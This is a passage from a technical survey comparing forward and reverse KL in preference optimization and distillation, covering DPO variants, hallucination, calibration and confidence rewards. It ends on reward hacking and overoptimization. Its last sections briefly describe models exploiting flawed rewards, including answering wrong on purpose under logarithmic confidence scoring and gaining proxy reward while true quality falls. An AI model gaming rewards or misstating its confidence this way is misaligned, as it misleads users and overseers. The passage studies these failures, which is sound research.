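Here w is the preferred response, l is the rejected one, and m is the reward margin that the policy implies. Training needs no reward model and no sampling.

Reverse KL enters only through the formula for the best policy. The loss itself is a forward KL from the annotators' choices to the choices the policy predicts. With enough data and a policy flexible enough to match the tilted target, the fit would still end at that target. The dispute is about what happens when the data are too limited or the policy is not flexible enough.

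### The case that DPO behaves like forward KL

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, extended DPO from two responses to K responses sampled from the reference model. A reward model determines each response's target share of the group, and the policy's probability ratios determine its predicted share. They proved that, as K grows, the gradient of this extended loss approaches the gradient of the forward KL from the tilted target to the policy. Their method, EXO, swaps the target and predicted shares, which turns the loss into a reverse KL and makes its gradient match that of RLHF.

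Ji and colleagues also explain why a language model may be unable to match the tilted target. A reward model scores finished responses, but a language model picks one token at a time. To match the target, the language model would have to set its first-token probabilities to reflect the rewards of every response that could follow. They cite a 2021 proof that models of this kind cannot represent every such distribution. This argument is better than the one based on a single bell curve, though it doesn't show how large the mismatch is in practice.

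The proof about DPO needs many responses per prompt, and ordinary DPO has two. For pairs, EXO replaces the annotator's label with probabilities 1 − ε and ε, and its loss is

σ(m) log( σ(m) / (1 − ε) ) + σ(−m) log( σ(−m) / ε )

The direction still matters here if annotators disagree. Suppose 80% of them prefer A to B and the policy can fit any margin. DPO's loss is smallest when the policy predicts that 80% prefer A. EXO's loss is smallest when the policy predicts 94% if the smoothing constant ε is 1%, and 98% if ε is 0.1%. EXO therefore exaggerates the majority view, and does so more when ε is smaller.

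Ji and colleagues trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the results. PPO, in the last row, is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

| Training | Wins against SFT model | Wins against the preferred summary |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| EXO on pairs | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| DPO with a reward model | 70.0% | 41.0% |
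| EXO with a reward model | 88.5% | 64.0% |
| PPO | 77.0% | 52.0% |

The two rows for pairs differ in label smoothing as well as in direction. The reward-model rows use soft labels for both methods, and EXO still wins by about 20 points, which is good evidence that swapping the direction helped. Some of the gain may come from faster learning, because both methods used the same settings but EXO's loss starts with a larger gradient. At the start of training, when the margin m is zero for every pair, the gradient with respect to m is more than twice as large for EXO with ε at 1% as for DPO.

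Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, generalize DPO and EXO by allowing any f-divergence between the labels and the policy's predictions. They put the policy first in the divergence and call DPO "reverse KL", although it is forward KL in the usual convention. On dialogue data, the model trained with their best α-divergence (α = 0.1) beat the dataset's preferred response 56% of the time, compared with 51% for EXO and 37% for DPO. Because α = 0.1 is close to EXO's end of their scale, their results agree with those of Ji and colleagues despite the opposite names.

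On standard chat benchmarks, the gains were smaller. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, f-PO won 45.3% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 44.7% for SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. These tests measured quality, not variety. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) notes that the pairwise version of f-PO does not generally keep the original best policy, as the example with 80% agreement also shows.

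### Changing the penalty inside DPO

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, changed a different part of the method. Their f-DPO replaces the penalty for leaving the reference model and then repeats DPO's derivation. With t = π(y)/ref(y) and f′ for the derivative of the generator, the reward implied by the best policy is

r(y) = β f′(t) + constant

This holds if the penalty becomes infinitely steep as a response's probability approaches zero, so that the best policy never drops a response entirely. Forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon all qualify. Total variation and chi-squared, which other researchers use against reward hacking, do not. The loss is still −log σ(m), but the margin is now:

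Reverse KL: m = β ( log t_w − log t_l )

Forward KL: m = β ( 1/t_l − 1/t_w )

Jensen–Shannon: m = β ( log( t_w / (1 + t_w) ) − log( t_l / (1 + t_l) ) )

The reverse-KL version is ordinary DPO. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 2% and the rejected one 4%, and β is 0.1. The table shows the margins for three policies.

| Policy: preferred / rejected | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
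|---|---|---|---|
| 4% / 1% | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 16% / 4% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.004% / 0.001% | 0.21 | 350 | 0.21 |

Ordinary DPO gives the three policies the same margin, because each makes the preferred response eight times more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference policy. The forward-KL margin depends mostly on how far the rejected response's probability has fallen. If that probability stays at its reference value, raising the preferred response's probability adds at most β to the margin.

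Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data, then sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. On their α scale, reverse KL is at 0 and forward KL at 1.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
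| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Roughly as the names predict, variety increases and accuracy falls toward forward KL. Entropy followed the same order in tests on movie reviews with β at 0.1. But accuracy here is presumably the share of test pairs that the policy ranks correctly, which would be 50% by chance. At 54.3%, the forward-KL model had learned little about what annotators prefer, which also gave it little opportunity to lose variety.

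The formulas suggest that this is because forward KL requires far less change from the reference model at the same β. To predict a preference with 88% confidence at β = 0.1, ordinary DPO has to make the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's about 485 million times what it was under the reference. The forward-KL loss reaches the same confidence once the rejected response falls to 1/21 of its reference probability, even if the preferred response's probability doesn't change. The table therefore can't separate the effect of the penalty's direction from the effect of its strength. A fair test would tune β for each divergence and compare them at equal accuracy.

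Wang and colleagues found that calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right, grew during training and that a larger β limited the growth. They also proved that fine-tuning can increase this error by at most 2√(2 KL). The error cannot exceed 1, and the bound reaches 1 at a KL of only 0.125 nats, so the bound is of little use for policies that have moved further.

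### The case that DPO is mode-seeking

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Ji and colleagues. They trace mode-seeking behavior to on-policy sampling and to what they call a negative gradient, which directly lowers the probability of bad responses instead of only raising that of good ones. PPO has both, and DPO has only the negative gradient. SFT on preferred responses has neither, and they classify it as forward KL.

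They tested the features on small artificial problems, on language models rewarded for the length of their responses, and on standard preference data. When the reward favored very short responses, which the reference model rarely wrote, fresher samples helped and DPO did much better than SFT trained on the preferred responses. When the reward favored responses of about average length, all the methods performed similarly. So the features matter when good responses are rare under the reference model.

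A version of DPO that regularly sampled new responses and ranked them with a reward model learned fastest on the length tasks and beat both ordinary DPO and on-policy reinforcement learning. Its loss was the same as ordinary DPO's, so the improvement over ordinary DPO came from changing the data source.

The two theoretical results don't strictly conflict. The forward-KL result describes the gradient of an extended loss with unlimited samples, while the negative-gradient result is mainly about speed. For suitable data, a step that also pushes the rejected response down widens the gap between the two responses at least as much as a step that only pushes the preferred response up. Tajwar and colleagues call this mode-seeking because the policy concentrates on some good responses sooner, but faster learning doesn't by itself mean the policy ends up ignoring the others.

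Training a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses and raised the probability of responses outside the dataset. In a larger Mistral model trained on pairs whose responses differed more in quality, the preferred responses became more likely, as intended.

### What the pairs leave free

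A divergence penalty is an average over all possible responses, whereas f-DPO's loss for a prompt depends on only two. In the last row of the margin table, the policy has 99.995% of its probability on responses outside the pair. If those other responses keep their relative proportions, the forward KL from the reference is about 0.40 nats, compared with 0.03 in the first row. A forward-KL penalty would therefore discourage this shift. But the f-DPO loss derived from that penalty falls, because the margin rises from 0.35 to 350, and with one label per pair a larger margin always lowers the loss.

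Individual training steps can have the same effect. For the policy in the first row, the forward-KL loss pushes the rejected response down eight times as strongly as it pushes the preferred one up. Suppose a third response, outside the pair, has a probability of 60%, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many others. In a model with one adjustable score per response, a small step then makes the third response more likely and the preferred one less likely. Under ordinary DPO, the two pushes are equal and the preferred response becomes more likely.

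These examples are simplified, since a real network shares its parameters across responses and the forward-KL loss flattens out early. But they show that changing f in an offline loss doesn't reliably produce the behavior its name suggests. The choice of f affects how the policy treats the two responses it trains on and how soon the loss stops changing the policy. What happens to other responses depends largely on how the network generalizes.

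A more direct remedy is to measure the penalty on text from the policy itself. Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, do this with a loss they call PMLE. It resembles DPO, but it leaves the reference out of the margin and adds a separate reverse-KL penalty. A later version of the work, *Beyond RLHF* (2025), reports results on Reddit summaries:

| Training | Win rate, 2.8B model | KL from reference | Win rate, 6.9B model | KL from reference |
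|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3% | 64.4 | 55.6% | 54.5 |
| PMLE | 49.1% | 31.4 | 59.0% | 24.2 |
| RLHF | 72.0% | 24.9 | 82.0% | 24.4 |

The model trained with PMLE moved about half as far from the reference model as the one trained with DPO, and it won slightly more comparisons. Both methods use reverse KL in theory, so the difference probably comes from PMLE measuring its penalty on new samples. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar approach, SPO, which adds a KL term over the model's whole output distribution to prevent unwanted shifts beyond the preference data.

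The reference model also limits what the policy can learn from the pairs. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that a distilled model makes a poor reference because it has lost rare behaviors, so pairs sampled from it will seldom contain them. In their tests on small SmolLM2 models, aligning before distilling gave higher rewards. They also claim that DPO's gradient nearly vanishes when the preferred response is rare under the reference. That can't be true at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference and every margin is zero.

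### Learning a distribution from preferences

Yun and colleagues object to the standard RLHF objective itself, whichever direction the loss follows. In most of machine learning, a penalty that keeps a model near its starting point should weaken as data accumulates. If the penalty's weight β shrinks toward zero, the best policy becomes deterministic and always gives the highest-scoring response. If β stays fixed, the policy remains tied to the reference however much data there is. They conclude that the objective encourages degenerate solutions and that DPO has the same problem.

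Their alternative starts from an ideal language model π* and assumes that its probabilities determine how often annotators prefer one response to another:

P(a preferred to b) = π*(a)^γ / ( π*(a)^γ + π*(b)^γ )

If 80% of annotators prefer a, then a should be 4 times as likely as b when γ = 1, and 16 times as likely when γ = 0.5. Preferences now define a distribution with some spread, and more data should bring the policy closer to it. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) similarly aims to match the distribution of preferred responses.

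*Beyond RLHF* proves that three losses based on this assumption converge to π*, with a forward-KL error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n preference pairs. The loss with the best guarantee minimizes a reverse KL, even though the error is measured in forward KL. This is possible because the theorem assumes the policy can represent π*, so both directions have the same minimum. The reverse-KL loss does better because it trains the policy on its own samples and uses the fixed pairs only to fit a reward model.

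In practice, this reverse-KL loss is the RLHF objective plus an entropy bonus of weight γ. With the smaller summarization model, it won 73.0% of comparisons, and with the larger one 84.0%, only 1 to 2 points more than RLHF. The correction did not harm quality in these experiments, but no measure of diversity was reported, so it is unclear whether it keeps more variety.

### Separating entropy from loyalty to the reference

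Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), motivated by a concern about minority opinions, arrive at nearly the same objective in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% the other, and the reference model gives both the same probability. At β = 0.1, the best policy under RLHF or DPO raises the four-to-one odds to the tenth power, so it gives the majority answer 99.9999% of the time.

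They point out that the KL penalty does two jobs with one weight:

−β KL(π || ref) = β × entropy of π − β × cross-entropy of π with ref

The first term is an entropy bonus, and the second penalizes responses that the reference model considers unlikely. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives the entropy its own weight, α, and the corresponding loss on pairs is

−log σ( α log( π(w)/π(l) ) − β log( ref(w)/ref(l) ) )

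The best policy is the DPO policy raised to the power β/α and rescaled. This is like raising the sampling temperature, but on whole responses instead of single tokens, so the ranking of responses by probability stays the same. Raising the temperature token by token doesn't guarantee this and soon produces gibberish.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's preference data and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They compared SPL with DPO at various temperatures, using three measures of diversity and three of quality. SPL gave the better trade-off in all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. It was best in six of the nine when compared with a wider set of sampling methods.

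For math, they trained another Mistral 7B model and took 128 samples per problem. On the hardest grade-school problems, SPL solved 10% more than DPO and needed 84 samples to match DPO's result with 128. Ordinary DPO was better on easy and medium problems. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, DPO was less well calibrated than the SFT model it started from. SPL with a large enough α was better calibrated than both and about as accurate as DPO.

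This is the best evidence here that an offline loss can preserve variety while keeping the log ratios of ordinary DPO. However, Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, while their formula suggests that the cause is the penalty's small weight. With α = β = 1, which is ordinary DPO with a strong penalty, the best policy would also give the two answers four-to-one odds. SPL can preserve these odds with a weaker pull toward the reference, but it has the usual drawback of an entropy bonus. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a response that is a million times less likely than another under the reference becomes only four times less likely if people like the two equally. This may be why quality fell at high α, and why SPL worked best at settings between DPO's and fully proportional representation.

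## Whether changing the divergence reduces hallucination and hedging

Forward KL is a common explanation for hallucination. ICLR Blogposts' *On LLM Knowledge Distillation*, for example, suggests that forward-KL distillation makes students hallucinate because it pulls them toward an average of the teacher's outputs. Such explanations tend to combine three separate claims. The first is that a model with limited capacity, when trained to cover its whole target distribution, puts probability on invalid text that lies between valid answers. The second is that examples alone cannot teach a model to produce everything valid and nothing invalid. The third is that concentrating a model's probability on its best answer reduces mistakes but also removes signs of uncertainty from its output. Each claim holds under some conditions, and each has different implications for the choice of divergence.

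### Text between the right answers

*Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) analyzes text generators that pick several words at once, which can combine parts of two correct answers into a wrong one. Suppose the target writes "Marie Curie" half the time and "Albert Einstein" the other half. A model that picks the first and last names independently can get the frequency of every word right and still write "Marie Einstein" or "Albert Curie" half the time. Its forward KL is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while its reverse KL is infinite.

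Most language models choose one token at a time and take the earlier ones into account, so they avoid this error. A limited model may still confuse two contexts, but committing to one answer doesn't always help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", but the model uses only "out of" in both cases. Trained with forward KL, it writes "her" and "his" equally often and is wrong half the time. If it always writes "her", it is wrong about every man, which is also half the time. They prove that no trigram model can do better.

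### What loss truncation and MixCE measured

Some fabrications are already in the training data. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, studied Gigaword, a dataset that pairs headlines with text from news articles. They checked 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text. One headline said that a Microsoft upgrade would be available on Thursday, though the text gave no day. A model that gives such headlines a high probability has to invent dates. The headlines with new facts had an average log loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the others.

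Loss truncation uses this difference. It first trains a model normally, then ignores the fraction c of examples with the highest loss. The aim is to approximate total variation, which a few bad examples cannot dominate. Kang and Hashimoto prove that

(total variation)² ≤ ½ KL(kept data || π) + 2c + c²

But they used c = 0.6 for the headlines, which makes the last two terms add up to 1.56. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at that setting.

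They did measure factual accuracy. Human raters scored how much of the information in each headline appeared in the article:

| Headlines | Factuality rating |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 3.63 |
| Loss truncation with rejection sampling | 3.79 |
| Ordinary training, beam search | 3.51 |
| Ordinary training, plain sampling | 2.96 |

Rejection sampling here means choosing from the 10% of sampled headlines to which the model assigns the highest probability. It lowered a diversity score from 0.88 to 0.12. Raters scored truncation only in combination with rejection sampling, so beam search, which also favors probable text, is a fairer comparison than plain sampling. The gap between truncation and beam search is only 0.28 points.

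Loss truncation still minimizes forward KL, but toward a target without the headlines that are hardest for the model to predict. Reverse KL to the original data might not have removed the invented facts, because a third of the headlines in that data contain them.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, come closer to testing direction. Their loss is

−η Σ data(y) log π(y) − (1 − η) Σ π(y) log data(y)

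The first sum is the usual SFT loss. The second is reverse KL without its entropy term, and minimizing it alone would make the model always produce the single most likely text. Since nobody can compute data(y) for human writing, Zhang and colleagues approximate the second term. They keep training on human text but multiply each token's gradient by η + (1 − η)π(token), which gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

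The first tests used artificial languages in which some word pairs never occur. In a 1,000-word language based on real web text, the model trained with forward KL gave impossible pairs an average probability of 0.00015, compared with 0.000006 for the model trained with reverse KL. But the reverse-KL model was much farther from the target distribution overall, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.33 instead of 0.08. In a random language of 50 words, reverse KL did worse on both measures. So reverse KL usually suppressed invalid output, but it lost much of its coverage.

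Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 with MixCE and with ordinary training, and asked people to compare the resulting texts. The raters preferred MixCE by 135 to 85 on Wikipedia text and by 139 to 79 on web text, but not on stories (111 to 119). They judged fluency, coherence, informativeness and whether the text made sense. Nobody checked the facts, and Zhang and colleagues write that they are not sure whether MixCE improves factuality. Research on distillation has the same gap. Gu and colleagues argued that reverse KL makes student models more truthful, but their headline comparison measured overlap with reference answers.

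### Direct tests on facts

In *Distilling What Matters*, Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) compared the effects of forward and reverse KL on factuality. They trained five student models on text the students generated themselves, using five random seeds for each. GPT-5-Mini then scored the students' answers from 0 to 100 for factual consistency with a reference answer.

| Student | ROUGE-L, forward / reverse | Factuality, forward / reverse |
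|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 17.0 / 18.0 | 16.7 / 17.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 16.1 / 15.1 | 15.7 / 13.3 |
| OPT 125M | 16.1 / 18.6 | 15.5 / 18.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.3 / 16.8 | 18.2 / 20.7 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 22.3 / 26.4 | 27.9 / 34.7 |

Four of the five students scored higher on factuality with reverse KL than with forward KL, and the average gain over all five was 2 points. This is the best evidence that changing the direction of the KL divergence can reduce factual errors. But for every student, the direction with better factuality also had better ROUGE-L, so the factuality scores may mostly reflect general answer quality. All the students were also weak, with factuality scores below 35.

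In tests of whether models learn facts, either forward KL did better or neither direction helped. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested 1-billion-parameter student models on open-ended trivia questions. For students trained from scratch, adding a moderate amount of forward-KL distillation to next-token prediction improved recall. Strong distillation reduced it, especially with reverse KL. For students that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, neither direction beat plain next-token prediction at any strength.

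He and colleagues trace this to the teacher's uncertainty. By that stage, a student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most confident, but only 5% in the fifth where the teacher was least confident. In that last fifth, training with either direction of KL reinforced the correct token about half as strongly as next-token prediction did. Next-token prediction is itself forward KL to recorded text, so replacing the text with a teacher did more harm here than the choice of direction.

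Their remedy uses reverse KL only on tokens where the teacher is most confident, and next-token prediction elsewhere. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, it raised average reasoning performance by 71% and reduced factual recall by 1 percentage point. Sengupta and colleagues do almost the opposite, using forward KL where the teacher is more confident than the student and reverse KL elsewhere. Their method beat both forward KL alone and reverse KL alone on factuality for four of the five students. Since both methods worked, reverse KL seems unlikely to have a general advantage when the teacher is unsure.

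In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reverse KL taught the model hardly any recent news and lowered its accuracy on tool use from 66.3% to 55.7%. A training method that prevents some fabrications can therefore also teach a model fewer facts.

### Producing everything valid and nothing invalid

Even a model with unlimited capacity would have seen only part of the valid text. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies what such a model could learn. In its setup, the valid strings form an infinite set K, which is one of a list of candidate sets. The learner sees random samples from K and has to generate new members. It is consistent if, given enough samples, it generates only valid strings, and it has breadth if it can generate all of them.

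Forward KL is infinite when a model lacks breadth, and reverse KL is infinite when it lacks consistency. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for most interesting lists of candidates, no model that writes one token at a time can achieve both breadth and consistency. The result applies to lists where a learner can never settle on the right candidate from samples alone.

Suppose that either every whole number is valid or all but one are. However many numbers the learner has seen, the exception could be one it hasn't, so it may produce the invalid number if it includes all the unseen ones, or miss valid numbers if it leaves some out. The learner can achieve consistency without breadth by always naming a number larger than any that has appeared so far, because it will then name the exception at most once. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already shown that consistency without breadth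 is possible for every countable list of candidates.

The theorem considers only whether a string's probability is zero. An ordinary language model gives every string some probability, so by these definitions it always has breadth and always hallucinates, even if it produces invalid strings extremely rarely. Later work looks at how often hallucination occurs. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some lists of candidates, allowing more hallucination adds no breadth. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that when the generator must also produce strings on time, hallucination makes breadth possible and can become rare but cannot disappear. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) points out that breadth and avoiding hallucination are each trivial alone, since a model can achieve the first by producing every possible string and the second by repeating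 its training examples.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that the conflict disappears if the learner also sees invalid strings labeled as invalid. It can then achieve both goals for every countable list. In the whole-number example, the learner only needs to be told the exception. This probably explains part of reverse KL's reputation for precision, since training with it requires a scorer, such as a teacher or a reward model, and a good scorer can identify bad text. MixCE has no such scorer and learns only from positive examples.

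### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues ask how often a model must make errors, even if its training text contains none. They compare generating a response with the easier task of judging whether a response is valid. Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible errors. Any language model can act as a judge by accepting the responses to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. Its rate of generating errors is then at least

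2 × (rate of wrong judgments) − |V|/|E| − δ

where the judgments are on an equal mix of valid responses and random errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that passes the threshold and the share of training text that does.

Minimizing forward KL, which is equivalent to minimizing cross-entropy loss, should make the calibration error δ small, at least for a flexible model. If δ is not zero, one can lower the loss by multiplying the probabilities of all accepted responses by the same factor and rescaling. But a calibrated model has to make errors wherever it cannot tell valid responses from invalid ones.

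Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. If 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays that appear exactly once, and each person has 364 possible wrong dates, the theorem implies that a calibrated model will almost certainly give wrong answers at least 18% of the time on questions from the same distribution.

Training with reverse KL would not teach a model dates it doesn't know. If the model considers all 365 dates equally likely, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right whether it samples a date or always says March 7. It can avoid the error only by declining to answer. A model that says "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question makes no such errors, but it is badly calibrated as a model of the training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucination inevitable only for base models (models straight from pretraining).

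How such theorems define a fact also limits what they show. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of this framework counts anything the source distribution can produce as a fact. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it made a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

### When committing helps

Always giving the most likely answer reduces errors when some answers are more likely than others. Suppose a model believes three possible answers have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, and these beliefs are calibrated, meaning that over many similar questions each answer is right that often. If the model samples its answer from these probabilities, it is right 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 44.5% of the time. If it always gives the top answer, it is right 60% of the time, but it then assigns that answer a probability of 100% instead of 60%.

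A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one pushes the model to put all its probability on the answer most likely to be correct. *SanSi* (2026) points out that this reward trains the model's answer but not the probability it assigns to that answer. A KL penalty limits the effect. The table gives the best policy when the reference model has the calibrated beliefs and the policy cannot tell the questions apart.

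| Penalty | Probability of the top answer | Correct when sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 44.5% |
| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 69% | 48.0% |
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 68% | 47.8% |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 98% | 59.4% |
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 91% | 56.6% |
| None | 100% | 60.0% |

The top answer is right 60% of the time in every row, so a model that gives it a higher probability is overconfident. Forward KL limits this overconfidence somewhat at β = 0.1, but changing β has a much larger effect than changing the direction of the KL.

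The direction of the KL divergence has a clearer effect on calibration when a small student imitates a teacher. In the earlier example of a student that confuses two contexts, forward KL led the student to give A and B 45% each and C 10%, which is how often the teacher produces them across both contexts. Reverse KL led it to give C 35%, far more than the teacher's 10%. In a toy model, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* finds that forward KL raises the student's entropy above the teacher's by exactly the divergence that remains between them. This extra entropy can accurately reflect what the student doesn't know.

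Measurements on real models fit the prediction that training for reward makes them overconfident. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but much less closely afterward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves, and that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes a significant loss of calibration to post-training as a whole, which usually includes SFT. Since SFT uses forward KL, the direction of the divergence can't be the whole explanation.

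The confidence that current models state in words can be just as unreliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging a writer's age. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. The paper tested only one narrow task and didn't compare models before and after training, so it can't show what caused the problem.

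### Spreading over answers and saying "I am not sure"

"Hedging" can mean spreading probability over many answers or expressing doubt, and a model can do one without the other. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong. The model was spreading its probability over many dates, but a user who asked once would have seen a single date and no sign of doubt.

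Conversely, a model can put all its probability on one piece of text that expresses doubt. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes models to state their confidence, using a loss that is lowest when all the probability is on the token for the right confidence level. A model whose confidence is always 60% should therefore output "60%" every time.

Whether a model says "I am not sure" depends on whether its training rewards saying so. In SFT, if the examples decline to answer some kind of question 30% of the time, forward KL teaches the model to decline about that often. In reinforcement learning, it depends on the reward. Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" earns nothing, so any guess with a chance of being right earns more on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that adding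 a few tests of uncertainty will not fix this while the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing with 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. Training with this reward can increase hedging even under a reverse-KL penalty. Suppose the reference model has 60% confidence in its top answer, but gives that answer 99% of the time and says "I don't know" 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy has odds of saying "I don't know" that are e^(0.6/0.1) = e⁶, or about 400, times those of the reference model, so it declines to answer about 80% of the time.

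### Rewarding stated confidence

A model can also give its best answer together with an honest probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains models to do this with a method called RLCR. If q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so on average a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is b and the model states it, the expected reward is b². In the example with three answers, giving the top answer with 60% confidence has an expected reward of 0.36. Giving the same answer with 100% confidence reduces this to 0.2, and giving the second answer with 25% confidence yields about 0.06. The best policy still always gives the top answer, but it now also states that its confidence is 60%.

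*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that scoring a model's confidence logarithmically would let it gain by answering wrong on purpose. In its example, a model that honestly reports 60% confidence would earn −0.07 on average, while one that gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), some published rewards are not proper scoring rules. One penalizes the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Without the smoothing, a model that is right 60% of the time would do best by claiming 100% confidence.

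*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward as RLCR in a different way. It starts with a penalty that depends on a risk threshold, much like the one Kalai and colleagues proposed, and averages it over all thresholds from 0 to 1. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the Brier score, and has models state their confidence in their reasoning as well as in the answer.

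*SanSi* calibrates the answer probabilities themselves by subtracting from the reward the probability the model assigned to its sampled answer. The best policy then keeps the probabilities at 60%, 25% and 15%. Across three seeds, this form of reinforcement learning was about as accurate as supervised training (71.7% against 72.0% on average) and had a lower calibration error in all three. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make models overconfident, and the usual right-or-wrong reward causes much of the overconfidence.

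The reward can still have little effect if a model starts out almost always claiming high confidence, because it rarely samples a lower figure for the reward to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this as a basic limit of such training and adds a round of SFT beforehand so that the model starts with a broad range of confidence levels. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. It describes a similar failure, in which the estimates made before reasoning collapse to a handful of values and never recover, and avoids it by training in two stages.

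## Whether any divergence penalty prevents reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model scores high on the reward used in training, called the proxy, without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a confidence reward with a small flaw in its formula can teach a model to express unwarranted certainty. Learned reward models are easy to exploit because they are trained on a limited number of human comparisons. They are less reliable on text unlike the text in those comparisons, and training pushes the policy toward any text that the reward model overrates.

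A KL penalty should help limit reward hacking by keeping the policy close to text that the reward model can judge. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), researchers first proposed the penalty in 2017 for a different purpose, to preserve what a model had learned in pretraining. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, it is still the most popular way to limit over-optimization in RLHF, while many alternatives have appeared and then disappeared by the next generation of models.

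### How the true score rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

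The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of KL(π || ref), and constants a and b fitted separately for each method, the gain in gold score was

Best-of-n: d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

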